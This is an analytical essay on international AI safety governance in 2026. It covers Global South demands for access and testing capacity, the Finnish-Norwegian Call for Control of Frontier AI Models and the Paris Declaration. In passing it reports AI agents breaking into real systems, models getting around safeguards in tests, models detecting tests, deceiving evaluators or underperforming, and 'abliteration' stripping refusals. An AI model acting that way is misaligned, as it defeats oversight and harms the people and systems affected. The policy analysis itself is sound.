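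After President Trump and leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord in Washington at the end of September, Indian industry experts said India should write its own framework to suit its languages, scale and emphasis on applications, but they disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough (Deccan Chronicle, *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact*, 2026).

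As the next step, Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, with safety as "the most important point". It would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). This list is close to the committee's view of safety as protection from harms that people already experience. Vaishnaw said that industry had to take primary responsibility and that laws alone could not regulate AI. On 23 October, he went further and said that the risks of AI now justified a law. He gave no date for the paper and no draft duties for companies.

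The consultation paper did not appear within the month. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to new developments in the most capable models. Indian officials had planned a paper mainly about deepfakes and harm to users, but were now delaying it because of frontier models, to which the New Delhi Declaration had given little attention.

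## The claim that access and capacity are part of safety

India is better placed than most developing countries to examine the AI it imports. It has many engineers, and its cybersecurity agency can already test one of Anthropic's restricted models. Governments without these advantages often say that they cannot make AI safe for their people until they have more computing power, data and skills. They therefore treat access to AI as part of safety, along with capacity-building, which is help with the resources and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

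Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI does harm where people use it, which is often far from where a company built it.
2. To protect its people, a country has to test AI systems under local conditions.
3. Testing takes computing power, data and skilled staff.
4. A country without these therefore cannot be safe.

No government sets out the argument in exactly these steps, but Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came close at the special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites her as saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and that a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

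### How the G77, the African Union and BRICS put it

Uruguay made this argument on behalf of the G77 and China in three statements between May and July 2026. On 13 May the group said that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside concrete efforts to close technological divides. It also objected to standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". The worry is reasonable because a government that agrees to a strict testing standard but has no testers will either break it or have to pay a foreign company to do the work.

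Five days earlier the Group of 77 had asked for access to data, computing power and foundational models on equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory terms. It criticised measures that restrict the flow of technology, which fits American export controls on advanced chips, though the group named no country. It also complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control the technology. That wording excludes China, which has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building in 2024. The group still wanted rules for the technology, and said in the same statement that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks.

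At the Global Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 listed four priorities: permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary funding for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. The first priority includes help for regulators, but none of the four mentions safety testing. The group wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The Dialogue could meet that standard even if no country became able to test AI systems, such as medical chatbots, before its hospitals used them.

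The South Centre, a Geneva think tank founded by developing countries, also warns about dependence on foreign AI in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), including systems that companies trained on the dependent country's national data.

The African Union pays more attention to risk. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a July 2026 study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan class it as a "governance advocate" because its public statements emphasise ethics, regulation and inclusion alongside development. But they note that the long-term dangers of advanced AI are peripheral in its continental AI strategy.

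BRICS leaders made the broadest claim in a separate statement on the global governance of AI, which they signed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. D'Auria reported for the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency that the leaders said every country has the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever its stage of economic development. The main summit declaration stressed the importance of the statement (BRICS, 2025). A right to develop AI goes well beyond the safety argument, since a country can test a model without being able to build one.

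India has chaired the more recent BRICS talks. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that at a meeting India led in September 2025, foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries. The ministers met again in New Delhi in May 2026. ATNews' *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs Adopt Joint Statement* reports that they considered international cooperation on AI essential to the future of the Global South because it improves access to AI resources and supports innovation. Despite the headline, the document was a chair's statement, which India issued after the disagreement over the Middle East. NDTV noted that AI was one of many subjects in its more than 60 paragraphs, and nothing suggests that AI caused the dispute. The leaders also stressed AI's opportunities in their September declaration.

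### Does harm occur where people use AI?

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes how altered audio clips and social media bots aggravated ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and how deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech did the same in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. OpenAI, which built ChatGPT in California, banned accounts that had used it to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.

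Poorer countries also have less capacity to respond when something goes wrong. Global Issues reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Six is very few for all the world's poorest countries, though the ratio exaggerates the difference in protection because rich countries have more computers to defend.

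The premise fits loss of control less well. The owners of the systems that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 could not have prevented the break-ins by examining the models first. AI can also cause harm before anyone uses it. The G77 complained in May that the Dialogue's agenda left out AI's environmental harm, including harm from mineral mining, which often takes place in developing countries.

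If harm follows use, wider use means more harm unless something else changes. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, come close to this point in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable and that limited access is mainly a deficit, and they want governments to ask who profits from the spread of a "brittle and risky technology". Companies that sell AI have an interest in wider use. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

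The safety argument is much stronger for capacity than for access, and governments that ask for both together make it look weaker than it is. Everyday use of AI increases a population's exposure, while the capacity to test, refuse or switch off a system reduces the danger. Supporters of wider access can reply that countries cannot opt out, since deepfakes and hackers also reach places that use little AI. This is true, and it is a reason for countries to be able to defend themselves, but it does not show that a ministry should buy more AI.

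### What can local tests find?

Language is the clearest case. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the Scientific Panel published a brief on capacity-building that recommends testing AI systems in a country's own languages to find where they are unsafe.

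Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because infrastructure and state capacity differ. A diagnostic tool that assumes a patient can get a blood test the same day may give bad advice in a clinic without a laboratory.

Other dangers are the same everywhere. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, and one good test is enough for both. Kenya then needs a result it can trust, which is hard to get because the companies that develop AI also carry out many of the safety assessments, as UN News noted in its account of the Scientific Panel's first report. Countries therefore need local tests of how a system works among their own people, and independent tests, which could be done anywhere, of what a model can do.

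### What does testing require?

The computing power needed to test an AI system depends on the test. To check a welfare system in the applicants' own languages, a ministry needs fluent speakers, a set of realistic applications, someone who can analyse the results and permission to use the system. An ordinary laptop may be enough. Running a large open model, or putting AI agents through thousands of trials, takes expensive processors. Training a frontier model takes vastly more, but testing a model doesn't require training one. Testing therefore justifies requesting less computing power and more people than the G77 does.

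The argument also leaves out permission to examine the models, which may matter more than computing power. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* quotes the Scientific Panel's finding that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A country could buy many processors and still have no way to examine a closed model. Even Britain's institute relies on companies' goodwill for its early access. The Panel also found that some models can recognise a test and deceive the people running it, which makes skilled staff more necessary than before.

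In Bridgetown, someone asked Prime Minister Mottley whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both. The buyer's ability to stop using the product "has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica.

A clause like this costs very little and requires no supercomputer. But it covers only services that the government or local companies buy, so it would not stop a criminal's agent on a foreign server. Barbados is also a tiny market, so a large developer might decline to sell there. Several Caribbean states negotiating together would have a better chance of getting developers to accept the clause.

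### Can a country without capacity be safe?

It is hard to dispute that without some capacity, either its own or shared with others, a country cannot know whether the AI it uses is safe for its people. The claim that such a country cannot be safe is too strong. Small countries rely on the work of larger ones for medicines and aircraft, and a health ministry without a laboratory can accept another regulator's approval, though it still needs a few people who can judge whether the foreign result applies at home. Capacity does not guarantee safety either. The United States has by far the most computing power, and its companies' models still broke into real systems.

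Results are easier to share if everyone describes them in the same way. At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that work across borders and tests in several languages. Chatham House considers these measures technical enough to survive geopolitical tension. They would also be cheap compared with a data centre, but they would not oblige developers to report honestly.

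### The danger of spreading powerful models

Models that help defenders can also help attackers, so wider access could make everyone less safe, including the countries that asked for it. Some supporters of wider access accept this. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls for safeguards so that openness does not lead to a "proliferation of risks". It proposes open licences with conditions, places to experiment under supervision, and shared public infrastructure built on efficient baseline models and multilingual datasets. Small models built for local needs, such as answering farmers' questions in Hausa, would be of little use to hackers.

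One reply is that testing a model does not require releasing it. Other governments, alone or through a regional body, could study restricted models in isolation, as India's cybersecurity agency does. This answers most of the objection, at least where the developer agrees and the testers can keep the model secure.

Another reply is that the dangerous capabilities are spreading anyway. The British institute's tests showed that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Denying a poor country's government access does not keep criminals from getting such models. This argument is weaker for the newest models, because a lag of a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws those models reveal.

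The G77's request for "non-discriminatory" access to foundational models is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would prevent a developer from refusing a powerful model to a government that plans to misuse it. Segun and colleagues describe this risk within Africa. In Uganda, for example, activists worry about facial recognition cameras, which police say have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Giving a state access does not always make its citizens safer, and governments obscure this when they speak only of "countries".

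### Would the money reach safety work?

Donors might fund a computing centre on safety grounds and then see it used entirely for other things. The July study by Iluobe and Selvan provides some evidence on this, because it shows what African governments emphasise in their own plans.

They examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. (They give the number of countries as twelve in their introduction, but they list and score thirteen.) They read each document in full and rated the strategies for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific a government is about carrying out and enforcing its plans.

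All fourteen strategies received the top rating for development. Ratings for safety varied much more:

| Country or body | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
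| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low |

When these governments do discuss safety, they focus overwhelmingly on near-term harms such as disinformation, privacy breaches, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks and found little about "structural" ones, among which they include concentrated power, weakened democracy, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

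The ratings are judgements based on what governments publish, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can deliver. They also left out some material because of language. Their sample covers countries ahead of most of the continent, where the majority of states have no AI strategy.

Their result is more convincing for loss of control than for their structural category as a whole. The G77, to which African states belong, complains about concentrated power in nearly every statement, and Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. Developing countries thus do discuss dependence, usually as an economic grievance, but they seldom discuss a model that nobody can control.

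Disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already present in Africa, so Iluobe and Selvan only partly accept the common explanation that safety is a luxury for governments still trying to provide electricity and schools. They also point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing rules, so a minister can act on them. A data protection office knows how to handle a leaked medical file, for example, but has no procedure for a frontier model on another continent and very little influence over one.

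In their 2025 paper, Segun and colleagues were more concerned about how little Africa is heard in the global safety debate than about how little African governments say about safety. They defined safety broadly, as protection against significant AI threats to humanity and the environment, and used the three categories of the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Even under this definition, they found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states measured. The continent had computer incident response teams but no dedicated AI safety institute.

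Both papers find that African institutions are too weak for the risks they face, but they differ on what to do first. Segun and colleagues start with the human rights of the people most exposed to economic and social harm, while Iluobe and Selvan most want African governments to take part in decisions about advanced AI before others settle the rules. Both aims need the time of the same few officials, but work on one can help with the other. For example, an African expert who has spent a year testing chatbots in Amharic or Yoruba will have something to contribute when the international network of safety institutes, where Kenya is still the only African member, discusses how to test AI agents.

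The worry about capacity funding is justified, because governments that give development top priority in every plan, and in six of thirteen cases say little about safety, will probably spend general funds on development. One answer is that some spending serves both development and safety. A statistician who can check a crop forecast can also check a loan model for bias, and an incident response team is useful whatever caused the incident.

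Another answer is to decide in advance what counts as progress. The South Centre asks for financing and "measurable progress", and Segun and colleagues propose things a donor could measure: an African AI safety institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, and an annual African Union forum on safety and security. Aneja and Gupta would add cheaper tools that a regulator can use without its own laboratory, such as procurement standards and disclosure requirements.

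Conditions of this kind conflict with the G77's demand that capacity-building be "country-led". Many of its members resent how donors have set their priorities for them in the past. A fund could reserve part of its money for testing and still respect this demand by letting each country choose which systems to test.

### Disagreement within the Global South

The statements Jahangir and Hendrix collected from the UN's high-level week in September 2026 show how much the common position leaves out. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against what it could do for health, schools and farming. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had expressed a similar feeling earlier in the year when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than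 AI" (quoted by Iluobe and Selvan).

Nigeria's national strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risks, and only Morocco's was rated as highly for safety in the July study. Shettima was probably objecting less to safeguards than to foreign calls to slow AI down, which many governments had taken up that week. Even so, "paranoia" is a poor description of those calls, because AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer.

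At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Whether pacing becomes gatekeeping depends on how it is designed. A limit on how fast the leading companies may advance would restrain them most and give others time to catch up, while a licence that only the richest companies can afford would protect their lead. Dar's condition is therefore a useful test for any proposal to slow AI down, but not a reason to reject all of them.

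Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, instead promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to give limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. If an agent based in Argentina hacked a bank in Barbados, the two governments would disagree about who should pay.

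The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity-building, and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also tied Africa's role in setting the rules to its minerals, and wanted more of the processing to take place on the continent. This is an argument about fairness and bargaining power, and it may well be a good one, since a supplier can make demands that a customer cannot. But exporting cobalt does not help a country identify which AI systems are unsafe for its people. The minerals bear on safety mainly through the harm that mining does to miners and rivers, if governments are willing to count that as harm from AI.

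Smaller states tend to be more specific about capacity. Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, warned that access to fast-moving technology means little without the ability to use and sustain it, as The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported. India demands capacity and also defends each nation's right to develop its own models.

These governments agree that they want money, technology and a say in decisions, but they disagree about whether anyone should slow frontier AI down. That is probably why the G77's statements cover those shared demands at length and don't mention a slowdown.

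### What the Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit produced

The first Global Dialogue gave these countries an audience of more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States played only a marginal role, which Aneja and Gupta regard as an important political signal.

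UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since the whole General Assembly adopted resolutions on AI in 2024. Press accounts of the Scientific Panel's report give a related figure of 118 countries. This matches a 2024 finding in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. That is a serious gap in representation, but it does not mean those countries had never taken part in discussions on AI.

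The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, sets out:

- AI can do much for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
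- Human rights, and above all the protection of children from AI-related harms, matter throughout the life of a system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The words "not access alone" are the most useful in the list because they separate two demands that the G77 usually makes together. None of the four areas is specifically about testing frontier models, and a co-chairs' summary does not bind governments.

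The Bridgetown summit came closer to joining access and capacity with safety. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text, and they excluded military uses.

Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a risk management framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. The framework would also include support to help every country put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year. Three days earlier, Gill had said of the plan, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

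The summit's main text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Sharing suits testing, which needs a lot of computing power for short periods. But universities, start-ups and ministries would compete for the same machines, so the pools would help safety only if their managers reserved time for testing.

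According to Mottley, participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland had launched such a call with Norway in September, yet Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reported that the Finnish transport ministry gave the summit's main message as human-centric, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly. Each side had accommodated the other's priority, which is easier in a text without obligations or a budget.

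Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would be the obvious source of money for local testing. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to pay into the fund and to finish the framework by November 2027.

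## The call to keep frontier models under human control

Finland and Norway lead a group of governments that want international control of the most capable AI models. Neither has a frontier developer of its own to regulate. They are concerned that models built in the United States or China could harm people everywhere, and they argue that states need a common body to deal with this risk.

The initiative followed warnings from inside the industry. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned on X about how fast AI was developing. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, 2026) reports that the heads of several large AI companies were also saying that development had to slow down. On 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported a remark by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, that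 the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

Støre's comparison is a good argument for taking such warnings seriously. It also shows the limits of Norway's power, because Norway can inspect a Norwegian arms company and refuse it an export licence, but cannot do the same to Anthropic or OpenAI. Støre needed the help of other governments, and was already in close contact with several of them.

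On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. At launch it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission.

### What the leaders asked for

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders argued that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. As evidence of danger, they cited recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards in tests and broke into real systems. They made separate requests to companies, governments and the members of the UN.

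The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before it is released or used. The word "mandatory" is awkward in a request to companies, because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, did say the same day that AI needs stronger regulation.

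The leaders also want independent evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". Sufficient access would have to include the model itself as well as the test data that developers choose to share. Ideally, evaluators would also get a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, because those safeguards can hide its capabilities. They would also need enough time and the freedom to report a bad result.

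The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to work on common standards and to tell one another about serious safety incidents. They also say that no region should be left without scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This position brings the Call closer to what developing countries ask for, and may have made it easier for the presidents of Kenya and South Africa to sign.

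The call's boldest proposal is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Exploring the idea falls well short of founding an institution. Stubb was more direct in the Finnish president's press release, Tasavallan presidentin kanslia's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he encouraged UN members to act so that such bodies would exist.

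Under the Call, states would meet when a model's capabilities cross a threshold, whichever country the model comes from. A summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB, which Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas reproduced, wrongly described an institution that summons states that cross the agreed limits. A government is more likely to accept an emergency meeting than a hearing at which it is accused.

Nobody who signed the Call asked for a pause. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and preferred cooperation. The Norwegian version of the quotation has "slowing development down" instead of "withdrawing". Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that allows people to keep control, which implies slowing down if people begin to lose it.

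### What a threshold and verification would have to mean

The leaders did not define a capability threshold. A usable threshold would need an agreed test, an agreed result that counts as crossing it, and some idea of what happens next. A threshold for hacking, for example, might be the ability to take over a simulated company network without human help. Governments would have to settle how often a model must succeed and how hard testers should try to bring out its full ability. Otherwise a model could stay under the threshold because it was poorly tested, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability.

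The threshold would also have to be set well below the level at which models become dangerous. If models that anyone can download stay about six months behind the best closed ones at hacking, states that meet when the first closed model reaches the threshold will have only about six months to fix security flaws in hospital and power networks before criminals can use a similar model.

The hardest part is what happens after the meeting. States could share defences, demand extra safeguards or ask the developer to stop training. If they have not agreed on any of these steps beforehand, they will have to negotiate while the model is running, and the country whose company built it will have the most reason to delay. More than two years after governments promised in Seoul to work out shared thresholds, the leaders behind the Call still referred to them only in general terms.

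Verification means checking independently that developers and governments do what they say. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company submitted for testing is the one it uses, with the same safeguards. They would also have to find out whether anyone is secretly training a more capable model. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Training a frontier model, however, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so large data centres are the natural place to check.

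Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, inspectors would have few countries to visit. But both governments would have to admit them to sites that may hold trade secrets or military work, because inspections that left out those two countries would miss most of what they are supposed to find.

### The Paris Declaration, commitment by commitment

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The French presidency (the Élysée) calls the text they discussed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the Paris Declaration and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Because developers also signed it, the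 text contains promises from the companies themselves, which the September Call does not.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but gave no deadline. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on dangers from the models themselves, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for "non-sensitive" findings only, but did not say who decides what is sensitive. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but a developer could also use the exception to keep an embarrassing result private.

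On responsibility, the signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with independent outside evaluation. This is the strongest language in the declaration, but it covers only standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so a developer in a country without such standards has none to comply with.

The developers' promise to disclose information is firmer than their promise to allow outside evaluation. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support evaluation by qualified outsiders only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Proportionality is reasonable because a translation tool needs less scrutiny than a model that can hack. The reference to existing practices is harder to defend, since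 a developer that gives outsiders little access now could change nothing and still keep its promise. Macron said that participants had committed to better independent and public assessment, which makes the text sound firmer than it is.

Developers accepted a clearer duty to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That duty goes further than the Call, which asks only for tests before deployment. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened during testing, so a rule covering only release would not have prevented them. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

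However, the shutdown duty covers only operations "within their control". No company can switch off a model whose weights are on other people's computers, or a stolen copy. The developers also did not say who would decide to use the mechanism, or on what evidence. It would be of little use if the decision rested solely with someone responsible for the next product launch, who would have a commercial reason not to use it.

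The passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, creates no duty for developers. They "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including through abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal signals behind a model's refusals. They also recognise the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. The caution is understandable, as some signatories publish open models, but the developers did not offer even to test, before releasing the weights, how easily others could remove the safeguards.

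Governments firmly promised to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation", on the normal condition that they have reasonable grounds. People could use these channels to report what an outside test would miss, such as a company ignoring warnings from its own staff. A confidential channel cannot stop an employer from suing, so its value will depend on whether governments change employment and secrecy law to protect the people who use it.

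The part on incident alerts is weaker because it sets no deadline for reporting and does not say which incidents a company must report. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential", saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, and wanted companies and governments to share information in good time, including early signs of serious harm. Governments also recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but did not commit to passing them.

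| Subject | September Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | No specific requirement; compliance with national standards throughout a model's life |
| Access for outside evaluators | Enough to assess risks | Where appropriate, and consistent with existing practices |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories see value in stronger reporting and alerts |
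| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | None |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Shutdown mechanisms | None | Developers build them, including for training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | None | Governments offer confidential channels |
| Open-weight models | None | Developers acknowledge the risk of removed safeguards |

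The Paris text is therefore stronger on what happens inside a company but weaker on what states would do together. Its signatories welcomed the September Call by name but adopted neither its mandatory testing nor its institution. The "cooperation mechanism" covers incident reports and would not set standards for models. The signatories listed verification among the areas where they considered results urgent, but did not explain in their commitments how anyone would carry it out.

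### Does the argument lead to a common body?

Supporters of the Call argue that AI models have already acted outside the limits people set for them, that the effects cross borders, and that no company or state can manage the risks alone. They conclude that states should consider a common institution.

The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence that models have exceeded their limits, because they involved real systems. According to a UN timeline, the UN's Scientific Panel went further in June and warned of "catastrophic harm", whether AI acts alone or malicious people use it. The break-ins were far from catastrophic. They show that developers' controls fail in practice, but not how bad the worst failure would be.

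The effects also cross borders. An agent on a server in one country can attack a bank in another, and companies sell the same model almost everywhere. But many cross-border problems have no global institution with the power to inspect anyone. Computer security teams in different countries, for example, warn each other about new viruses without one. Supporters of such an institution also need to show that informal cooperation is not enough for frontier AI.

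The claim that nobody can manage the risks alone is true of Norway and Finland, but less obviously true of the United States. Micaelsen said that there was no alternative to diplomacy when the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries. That concentration could equally make regulation easier, since the American and Chinese governments have authority over most of these companies. But neither government has an assurance that the other will show the same restraint. A common body that could verify restraint on both sides would provide that assurance, which is a better argument for the institution than the one in the Call. The Paris signatories also included international organisations among those that cannot manage all the risks alone, so they were not proposing to leave everything to one body.

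Even if states need to cooperate, they may not need a new institution. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wyckoff (2025) argued that only networked and distributed governance can keep pace with AI development. Wyckoff wanted to expand existing organisations and give poorer countries better access to the bodies that write standards, instead of consolidating global governance. The argument is convincing for test methods, because the international network of safety institutes finished its first guidance for evaluators within a few years of its launch. A treaty organisation might have taken that long to agree on its funding.

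Networks are less suited to verification. A group of institutes can agree on how to test a model, but it cannot enter a data centre without the owner's consent or require a government to attend an emergency meeting. The two ideas are compatible if the network develops the tests and a small institution has the authority to inspect data centres and call emergency meetings. The Call allows for this because it asks states to build on existing mechanisms.

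### The missing powers

The most obvious objection is that the governments with the most influence over frontier AI have not joined. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the Call. Some signed in Paris, but the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign either.

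When a journalist asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes, the minister conceded that the question was fair and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has. This answer explains why Norway signed the appeal better than it explains how the appeal would work. Supporters have a stronger argument, which is the size of their markets. The European Commission's president signed, and the EU can set conditions for companies that sell AI in Europe. Those conditions would not apply to a model that an American or Chinese company uses only at home.

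A club could also form first and admit others later. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, warns that a common framework cannot look like a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China. She thinks its legitimacy depends on giving frontier countries, "middle powers" and developing economies a voice. The Call's supporters come from several continents, which meets part of this condition. But if they write detailed rules before the United States and China join, those two countries may not see the rules as their own.

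### Would the rules protect the companies already ahead?

Compulsory testing could also help the largest companies keep their lead. They can afford evaluators, secure facilities and lawyers, and their experts would probably help to write the standards. A new competitor would then have to meet requirements designed around its rivals' methods. Pakistan has raised the same concern about countries, warning that pacing AI must not become gatekeeping.

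Supporters can answer that strict tests would not burden a start-up with a farming chatbot if they applied only to models above a certain capability. Public bodies could also carry out the tests and share the results, in keeping with the Call's demand that every region have access to trusted evaluation. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

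These answers work well for small developers and for countries that mainly use AI, but less well for a company or country that wants to reach the frontier, because it would face the full burden of the rules just as it began to catch up. That burden may be justified if the models are dangerous, since a newcomer's model can do as much damage as an established company's. It would be unfair to apply the rules only to newcomers, so models already in use should have to pass the same tests.

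### CeSIA's criticism

CeSIA, a French research centre that works to prevent major risks from AI, said after the Paris meeting that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc, who reported the criticism, also pointed out that the text sets no shared limits on risk. A developer that signed can therefore disclose a serious danger, support an evaluation that confirms it, and release the model anyway without breaking a promise on risk limits. Only a national authority could stop the release. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking its promises and establishes no body to judge whether a signatory has done so.

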